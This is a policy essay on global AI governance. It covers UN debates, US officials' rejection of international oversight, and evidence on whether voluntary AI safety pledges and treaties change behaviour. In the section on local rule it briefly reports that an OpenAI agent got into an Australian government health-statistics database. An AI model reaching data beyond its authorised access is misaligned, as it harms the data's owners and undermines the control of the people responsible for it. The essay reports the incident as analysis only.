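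*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, compares the statements that delegations made. It reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Uruguay's delegation read out the joint statement for the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, so it mentioned human rights when speaking for itself but not when speaking for the group. This is a small example of how a large coalition settles on what all its members can accept.

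The scholars also found no common ground among the delegations on basic principles of governance. Many delegations called for coordination but offered few proposals for where governments should deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The remaining theme was access to the technology and the ability to govern the conditions of that access. The scholars judged that this theme "could actually deliver some commitments" because it came up repeatedly in the statements and fits the UN's existing development work.

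The reasoning is sensible, but it partly reflects who was speaking. Most UN members would receive access rather than provide it, which helps explain why access was popular. Few countries would have to provide it, and the most important of them, the United States, had been alone in pushing back when the UN launched the Dialogue in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

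The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence: AI's promise for development alongside its wider effects, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" had its own set of discussions in Geneva but is not one of the four. The list records what the co-chairs heard, and delegations did not negotiate it as a set of commitments.

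Some campaigners worry about what a bargain over access would leave out. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups complained that discussion of human rights had been uneven. They urged governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue, not "solely" a development issue. Governments trade for what they want, and perhaps neither A nor C wants a clause that protects C's citizens from surveillance.

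### Adding issues without trading them

The strongest reply to defenders of the summits' broad agendas is that the theory is right but doesn't apply to the summits, because countries added issues without trading concessions across them. In New Delhi, no country had to act on safety to get access to AI resources. In the terms of the example, A and C each got roughly nothing because the promises on both subjects were so weak.

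Linking issues requires a condition, such as granting access only for as long as the tests continue. Without one, a longer agenda has the drawbacks that Koremenos and colleagues list and little of the benefit. The summits are therefore poor evidence against linkage, because governments have not tried it there. Making room on the agenda for developing countries' concerns may well have helped persuade them to attend, which a host might call a looser exchange, but it is much easier to get countries to attend than to accept restraint.

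The Group of 77 has come closer to naming a condition. It says in one statement that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside concrete efforts to close technological divides, including technology transfer on preferential terms. In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026) accepted that transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias are essential, but wanted "concrete support" so that all countries could put them into practice. In these statements, it does not name a specific duty that developing countries would accept in return for a specific amount of help.

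The help on offer is also uncertain. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* records. In July the South Centre still described a global fund as "proposed", and the Group of 77 spoke of "voluntary" financing. The UN already runs many smaller schemes. At the closing session in Geneva, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The official added that tools and research products were much more common than training. C would find it hard to conclude from this that the chance of delivery is safely above one third.

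Competition between suppliers could undo a link even if the money were available. China presented itself at the Dialogue's launch as an ally of developing countries and, CSIS reports, warned against AI governance becoming a game for a club of wealthy nations. If China gave C the same computing power without asking for safety tests, C would gain 3 instead of 2 and would have no reason to accept A's package. The main suppliers would first have to agree to require the tests, so a deal with poorer countries might depend on a deal between rivals.

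A smaller trade looks more feasible. Developing countries need help evaluating AI systems and reporting incidents, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. It quotes Urvashi Aneja of the research studio Digital Futures Lab, who calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the "least-discussed AI divides". If A paid for a testing laboratory in C, it would reduce the cost that made C refuse, and A would get the tests it wanted. A could pay year by year and stop if the testing stopped. This trade would need only two closely related issues. It therefore supports adding the issue that a reluctant country cares about, which is a much narrower case for breadth than the one the summit hosts have made.

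## Why the US government rejects global AI governance

Any deal that trades computing power for safety rules would need the participation of the United States, whose companies own much of the computing power and build most of the leading models. Officials in President Donald Trump's administration have argued against international control of AI for nearly two years. They have done so in Paris, New York, New Delhi and Washington, but what they reject has varied from speech to speech.

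In the first of these speeches, *Remarks*, Vice President Vance (2025) told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He complained that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse". But he did not reject international rules. He said that America did not want to act alone, and that trust between countries required "international regulatory regimes" that would help AI develop instead of strangling it.

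Seven months later the tone was harder, when Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control in global governance of AI", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A news report excerpted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* has "and" instead of "in", which would mean he rejected global governance altogether. In the UN's version, he objected only to central control and left room for looser kinds of governance.

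In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios dropped the qualification and rejected "global governance of AI" outright. He said AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", so he still seemed to mean control from above. That June the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, spoke of the need to "dispel the myth" of global AI governance developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has proposed (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

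Trump made the strongest objection, telling the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios was milder than Trump because he objected to where talks might lead, not to the talks themselves.

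The administration has consistently opposed giving any international body authority over how American companies develop AI, but it has been less consistent about whether voluntary cooperation is acceptable.

### Adoption and incumbents

Kratsios's economic argument is that countries benefit from AI only when people and companies use it, and that central control would slow adoption. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying it could have brought abundance but the world largely abandoned it.

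Kratsios's own account of what slows adoption gives the argument little support. He blamed slow adoption in the United States on a lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation. He said developing countries also lack money and technical skill. None of these obstacles is an international rule, but few such rules exist, so the argument is a prediction about rules that governments might make later. Shared rules could speed up adoption by reducing uncertainty for companies that sell in many countries. Kratsios prefers to update existing national rules sector by sector, which would give a medical device maker familiar rules at home but not the same rules abroad.

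The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because accidents, construction costs and national politics held back nuclear power far more than the International Atomic Energy Agency did. The agency promotes civilian nuclear energy as well as inspecting nuclear facilities.

Vance and Kratsios both argue that restrictions protect the companies that already dominate. Vance's example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said it burdens smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some block European users as a result. Suppose a rule requires tests that cost $5 million for each new model. Testing one model would take 0.05 per cent of yearly revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, but half at a start-up that brings in $10 million.

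Whether a rule burdens start-ups depends on how governments write it. If it covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a start-up with a cheaper model pays nothing, and the tests add less than 5 per cent to the cost of any model covered. Most proposals for a treaty on frontier AI include a similar threshold. The argument that regulation burdens small firms is much stronger against general laws such as the GDPR, which apply to those firms too.

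The administration could point out that two of the largest AI companies want international standards. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked the Security Council for them on 23 September. An incumbent that expects to meet a standard may well want its rivals held to it. But Amodei had also called on AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access to their work, which would burden Anthropic too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also an incumbent, called the fears behind these proposals overblown, which suggests that what large companies want from regulation depends on what they sell.

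The absence of rules does not guarantee competition either. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in 2025 that a handful of companies in a few countries already build the most advanced models. Kratsios also proudly told his audience in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. For a start-up that cannot match it, this spending is a bigger obstacle than the cost of safety tests.

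### Censorship, tyranny and local rule

The political argument is that anyone with the power to make AI safe could also misuse it. Vance promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, because he thought it made companies police opinions that governments call misinformation. At the Security Council in 2025, Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes states more likely to use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

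Fear of censorship is a reasonable objection to international rules on what a model may say. Many governments that imprison journalists would welcome an international body that could define misinformation. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report serious accidents or to keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A treaty limited to such duties would give governments little means of censorship, although inspectors with access to data centres could still abuse that access.

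Supporters of global AI governance also fear concentrated power, but they see international rules as a check on it. Yoshua Bengio warned the Council in 2025 that AI could lead to a disproportionate concentration of economic, political or military power. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies" having so much power over everyone else.

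The American government's own power over AI complicates its argument, because a national government can centralise control over AI without the UN. Roytburg reports that Trump, in a post that singled out Amodei, wrote that his administration had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. She adds that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the administration had stalled the release of one of the company's models.

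Kratsios also argues that governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". This argument is persuasive for many uses of AI, because countries have different school systems, medical regulators and ideas about privacy. It's hard to see why they should all have the same rule on AI tutors, for example.

The US position is less persuasive when the harm crosses a border. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that, on the day the Security Council met in 2026, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Australia can regulate how Australians use AI, but it has no inspectors in OpenAI's laboratories and no direct say over how the company tests its agents. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes Bengio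 describing a danger that "none can contain alone". American law could address part of this problem, since the company is in the United States, but then Australia's safety would depend on decisions made in Washington.

Local governance also means that other countries may choose rules that the United States dislikes. Vance invited foreign governments to follow the American approach "if it makes sense for your nations", but he also said that America "cannot and will not accept" governments putting more pressure on US technology companies that operate abroad. An EU law is local in Kratsios's sense, because European governments and their elected parliament make it for Europeans. The two positions are consistent only if a country's right to govern AI ends where its rules burden American companies abroad. Defenders might answer that European rules affect products and speech far outside Europe,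 but that is a reason to negotiate, which Vance did not offer to do.

### Climate, equity and existential risk

The US government also objects to the scope of global AI governance. In 2025 Kratsios told the Council that "ideological fixations" on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" were dangers to progress. In New Delhi he called climate and equity "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization". The administration suspects that people who failed to get the rules they wanted on other subjects are now using AI to get them. Trump made the connection explicit in 2026, when he said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

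A risk can be real whatever the motives of the people who raise it. Data centres do use large amounts of electricity, and some of the people who warn about losing control of AI, such as Altman and Amodei, are building it. The US objection to a broad agenda is fairer, because a government that dislikes international climate policy has reason to resist climate clauses in an AI agreement.

These objections make it harder to win American support by narrowing the agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the US to accept a text more readily if it covered only extreme risks from advanced models. Leaving out climate and equity would meet two of the administration's objections, but the text would still be about existential risk, which Kratsios put on the same list. To avoid that objection, a narrow text would probably have to present the subject as a matter of national security, in terms of hacking or biological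 weapons.

Kratsios shares one concern with developing countries. He argued that concentrating on speculative risks "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy, and the South Centre likewise wants development to come first. But the South Centre wants technology sharing to be compulsory, while Kratsios wants governments to buy the technology.

### Symbolic or a sacrifice

In New Delhi, Kratsios told governments that they could put their people first without taking part in joint efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, his remark applied only to those two kinds of effort. But he recommended only partnerships with the United States, so his listeners could reasonably take the remark as a criticism of multilateral agreements in general.

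This argument has some merit, because an agreement is symbolic unless it commits governments to something, and any commitment limits their freedom. Critics such as Amba Kak, who called the New Delhi declaration generic, agree with Kratsios that agreements without commitments are empty. But they conclude that governments should promise more, while Kratsios concludes that governments should stop making such agreements.

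The weaker half is the idea that limiting a state's freedom sacrifices its self-determination. International courts have long taken a different view. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry arms for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that a state exercises its sovereignty when it enters into an international commitment. The precedent is slightly awkward because Germany had accepted the treaty after losing a war. Consent means less when a country is too weak to refuse, as a small country also is when it negotiates over AI with the United States or China.

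Civil aviation is an exception to this dilemma. The Chicago Convention of 1944 is a binding treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards on matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft safety. Under Article 38, a government that finds it impracticable to follow a standard can notify the organisation of the difference and apply its own rule. States therefore keep final control over their own rules, yet most of the rules are similar everywhere. The United States hosted the conference that drew up the convention, and it publishes a list of its own differences from the standards. However, other countries need not recognise licences that fall below the minimum standards.

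Governments could treat methods for testing models or reporting incidents in the same way. The arrangement would suit subjects on which countries mainly want to coordinate. It would not stop a race, because a country that gained by racing alone, as in Gan's game, would opt out. Stopping one requires a rule that limits governments' freedom. Kratsios is right to call this a sacrifice, but he leaves out that governments would get the same limit on their rivals in exchange.

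Voluntary cooperation can also have practical results. For example, the American centre helps to convene a network of institutes that test advanced models. The administration seems to accept that some international efforts are worthwhile. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a day after Kratsios's speech, and in September 2026 it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

### Votes at the United Nations

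In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who review the evidence. The resolution passed by consensus, so the United States did not insist on a vote. Kratsios gave his first speech to the Security Council a month later.

The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while many American allies voted in favour. The US delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

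The Panel has no power to regulate. The Assembly limited it to non-military uses of AI and asked it for assessments that inform policy without prescribing any. A government that objected only to "centralized control" could have accepted that, so Kratsios's warning about drift better explains the vote. Experts who define the risks may influence the rules that governments later write.

Voluntary international rules can become binding. The voluntary procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals turned into the Rotterdam Convention within a decade. But the United States signed that convention and never ratified it, so it is not bound by it. American exporters still have to deal with the import decisions of countries that did join, which is a burden, but a smaller one than losing self-determination.

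The United States also objects to UN texts on subjects other than AI. Governments had planned to approve a non-binding declaration on pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries blocked this. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with only the United States, Argentina and Israel opposed (allAfrica (2026)). Some of the hostility to the Panel may therefore be more about the UN than about AI. If so, moving the same work to another forum might help more than rewriting it.

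### Exports, partners and self-policing

The administration's alternative to global governance is mostly commercial. Its American AI Exports Program sells foreign governments and companies a package of American chips, data centres, models and software, which officials call the "AI stack". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes several additions. Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages. The Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help public services use the technology. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank, and American agencies such as the Export-Import Bank are offering new finance.

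These are domestic programmes, and announcing them created no duty under international law. A future administration could close them. But a buyer that signs a contract or borrows money through these programmes takes on obligations that a court or arbitrator can enforce. A country could therefore avoid all AI treaties and still have binding commitments to American companies and lenders.

Kratsios described the result as "real AI sovereignty" and told buyers of American infrastructure that "it's yours". Owning a data centre gives a country some control, especially over where its data stay, but the country would still need new chips every few years, and American export rules determine who can buy them. Kratsios criticised the previous administration's "diffusion framework", which put India and other partners in what he called a second tier for exports. Partners gained when Trump repealed the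 framework, but they had no more say in the repeal than in the original rule. A treaty on access to chips would offer them more protection.

The fund is at the World Bank, an international organisation with 189 member countries and a large bureaucracy. The administration is evidently willing to work through such a body when it distributes money for American technology. This fits the view that the administration objects to international authority over American companies, not to international organisations as such.

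The administration also organises groups of like-minded countries. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. At its second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

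Helberg used "digital sovereignty" for the belief that a country should build and control every layer of the technology within its borders. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs while specialising and trading with trusted partners. His approach makes economic sense because no country makes everything that advanced AI requires, but it also benefits the country that sells the most valuable parts.

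Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the declaration. Both officials presented it as a shared approach to policy, and neither mentioned duties or ratification, so it looks like a political commitment with the same legal status as the summit declarations, though its title does not settle this. It is also a joint international text about how governments should regulate AI. The United States has therefore begun practising global governance with a smaller group, unless the term excludes voluntary texts, in which case it also excludes much of the UN's work on AI.

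The US takes the same approach at home. In late September 2026, leading AI and technology companies signed an accord at the White House to "self-police" their development of AI (Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026)). The headline's term "morally binding" is not a legal category. Companies cannot conclude treaties with each other. They can sign enforceable contracts, but the word "morally" suggests that this accord is not one. American regulators can sometimes act against a company that misleads customers about its practices, so breaking a public promise might have legal consequences in some cases, but that would not give other governments a right to complain on behalf of their citizens.

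### The replies

Days before Trump's speech to the General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries, including Germany and Canada, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. They also wanted a global oversight body similar to one Anthropic had proposed (Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Neither the United States nor China joined the call.

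France, which organised the Security Council's meeting, argued for international involvement on security grounds. It said AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A government can choose to accept more risk for its own citizens, but an epidemic started with the help of a badly protected model would spread to other countries. This is a better answer to Kratsios than an appeal to multilateralism, because it is consistent with the principle that governments should put their own people first.

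Some replies did not ask for strict regulation. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, wanted the Council to prepare common defences before a disaster but warned against both over- and under-regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused major powers of using their dominance in AI to seek "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity". China refused to join the European-led call, so it is hard to know how much control over its own companies it would accept.

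The administration could not as easily dismiss the American companies' reply as foreign interference. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels for sharing safety information. He said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. Both companies had released new models in the week or so since the two men called for a slower pace, which lends some support to their argument that voluntary restraint is not enough.

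Trump's main reason for rejecting global AI governance has been competition with China. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving specifics, but did not want to give up America's lead. At the UN, he said that the US was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

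This is a good reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing an agreement that also restrains China, if the United States could verify China's compliance. A country with a large lead may still prefer to keep racing because it expects to win. Trump has also called the existential threat a "hoax", so he may see no dilemma to solve. If so, his disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how dangerous the technology is, which better institutional design won't resolve.

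Landau argued instead that American companies, not governments, built the frontier of technology. That supports leaving the engineering to companies, but it does not show that they should decide how much risk other people must accept. At least two of their chief executives don't want to make that decision.

Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The votes in February and October fit the description of the White House as isolated. But by Landau's count, about as many countries support the Declaration on AI Opportunity as joined the call for binding measures. Some of the declaration's supporters may like the American approach and others may want American chips, but their signatures don't show which.

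### After the September speeches

By late November 2026 the United States was less isolated at the UN. A General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI, but by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

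Russia had written the draft, which expressed support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). European governments had not adopted the American view. They had backed both bodies, so they probably objected to the sponsor or the wording more than to the idea. The result shows that support for a UN role depends heavily on who proposes it, and that even a non-binding text can lose dozens of votes.

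The administration's position barely changed in these months. It now accepts that AI needs some regulation, has brought companies together to promise restraint, and talks to China about incidents, but none of this gives an outside body any authority over American companies. The United States is due to host the next large meeting, the Group of 20 leaders' summit, in Florida in mid-December. As host, it will have more influence than usual over the agenda, but a joint declaration would still need the agreement of European governments that want binding rules.

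## Do non-binding commitments change behaviour?

The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises to international rules, and technology companies made another such promise at the White House in September 2026. These promises are useful only if they lead the companies and governments making them to act differently. This effect is hard to measure because people mostly promise what they already intend to do.

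Compliance rates can overstate how much a non-binding commitment changes behaviour. Suppose a summit asks 20 companies that build advanced AI to publish safety plans. Ten sign because they were going to publish one anyway. Two others sign, and one of them publishes a plan because it promised to, while the other does nothing. The commitment has changed the behaviour of one company, yet 11 of the 12 signatories (92 per cent) have complied, and none of the eight companies that didn't sign has published a plan.

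### Why high compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them. Those scholars concluded that violations usually come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity, so discussion and technical help work better than punishment.

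A treaty's compliance rate means little unless one knows the treaty's depth, or how much it requires states to change their behaviour, because states can choose easy treaties. Downs and colleagues compare someone who looks only at compliance to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

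They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the suspension lasts two periods. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the suspension has to last longer. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but Gan's race game has the same pattern, in that a promise of restraint fails unless a party would lose enough by breaking it.

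The history of arms control gives them some support. The superpowers largely observed SALT II for several years although it was never ratified, but the treaty let each side increase its long-range missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985. If the cruise missiles it allowed on bombers are counted, each side's nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Complying with SALT II therefore demanded less of the two countries than it seems.

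Downs and colleagues were also sceptical of the Montreal Protocol, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments ratified it. This objection applies more strongly to the modest limits of 1987 than to the later amendments, which phased CFCs out. By then the treaty also had trade restrictions and a fund, which fits their view that deeper agreements need stronger incentives. Downs and colleagues concede that a few arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, but point out that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time.

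Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from who signs it. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. In yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII had restrictions in 26 per cent of observations, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

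However, many countries changed their policies before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, beginning about four years before they accepted the rule. The IMF also preferred members not to sign until they had removed most of their restrictions. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore mixes the effect of signing with the effects of whatever led countries to sign.

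An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, and found that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. When von Stein also allowed for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, the effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost disappeared after that. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the standard method found.

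Simmons and Hopkins disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), arguing that a treaty can attract governments that mean to comply and still restrain them when they are later tempted to cheat. A government may also remove restrictions early because it plans to sign, so the treaty deserves some credit for changes made before the signature. They also argued that most of the drop in the treaty's estimated effect came from other changes in von Stein's model, particularly in how it dealt with time. With everything else held constant, allowing for selection reduced the effect only from about 14 points to 10 in the first year, and from 16 to 13 in the second. The second-year estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

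So even for a binding rule with 30 years of good data, specialists disagree about whether the promise had much effect, and the data on AI are far worse. Non-binding pledges also have different signatories from treaties, because a company that does not intend to comply loses little by signing. The signatories of an AI pledge are therefore likely to include some companies that were already meeting its terms and others that never will.

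### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 that set out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

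By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. Of the other eight companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had published none.

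It is harder to say how many frameworks exist because of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. So at most seven of the 16 published their first framework because they had promised to. However, Google DeepMind may have published its policy with the summit in mind, since it did so only four days before the companies announced their commitments.

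The timing is the best evidence that the promise mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. They might have written something eventually, but all three were unlikely to finish in the same fortnight without a deadline. The deadline also seems to have been the only pressure on companies to publish. METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 frameworks, and the total was the same nine months later. Companies that missed the deadline faced no consequences and did not catch up.

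Some of the frameworks leave out conditions that the Seoul text covers. According to METR's December 2025 edition, nine of the 12 frameworks named capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without extra safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight had conditions for halting its development. The Seoul text covers both, but only six companies' frameworks did: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. All 12 frameworks explained how the company could revise them. METR's findings show what the documents contain, but not whether the companies follow them.

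In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in a young field, since those industries have managed risk for decades. They are more concerned that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments. Commitments this vague are hard to break, so even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that they had changed a company's behaviour.

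Companies' promises to pause development also seem to have weakened as models became more capable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both kinds of halting condition.

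The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its AI Safety Index grades depend on its reviewers' judgement. The grades also don't separate companies that made promises from those that did not. Three companies failed overall: xAI, which signed at Seoul and published a framework; Mistral, which signed but had not published one by the end of 2025; and DeepSeek, which never signed. DeepSeek's grade is particularly hard to interpret because, as the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged, the index rewards self-governance, which is less common in China, where companies already have to follow AI regulations.

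The revisions to the pause commitments are more informative than the grades. Publishing a framework took some staff time and possibly caused the companies some embarrassment, but halting a leading model could cost billions of dollars and let a rival get ahead. Companies published their frameworks by the deadline and then loosened their commitments to pause, as Downs and colleagues would expect when there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

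### The White House commitments and the G7 framework

The most detailed study of voluntary AI commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had let outside experts try to make its models misbehave, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two scorers answered each question separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

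The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

The companies did best where the promise suited them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The study gives two averages for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model: 17 per cent if Palantir gets no points and 23 per cent if it gets full marks. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that generate either.

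Vague wording made some answers almost arbitrary. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without specifying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies may have done more than these scores show. A zero means only that the scorers found no public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. Some companies probably had good security that they preferred not to describe.

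The scores probably overstate what the promises achieved. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023 and did not compare signatories with companies that never signed. Companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be another example of the selection problem.

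Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' less formal commitments. The government had never set up a way to monitor those commitments, so it is hard to know how much difference it made that they stayed in place.

The reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct is meant to fill that gap. Companies answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, reported in the first round in spring 2025. Companies had never signed the code the way they signed the White House commitments, so filing a report is the clearest sign that a company takes part.

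Standard questions make it easier to compare companies and to notice when an answer changes from year to year. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and companies can choose not to report. The reports also describe practices without showing when or why they began, and a company could answer every question truthfully without changing anything it does.

### The record of treaties

Weak results from voluntary promises are an argument for treaties only if treaties work better. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed the evidence on treaties' effects in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine. They analysed 53 treaties.

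*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a review by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour.

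Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. In other fields, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement through a specific sanction, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, although the evidence for this was only suggestive.

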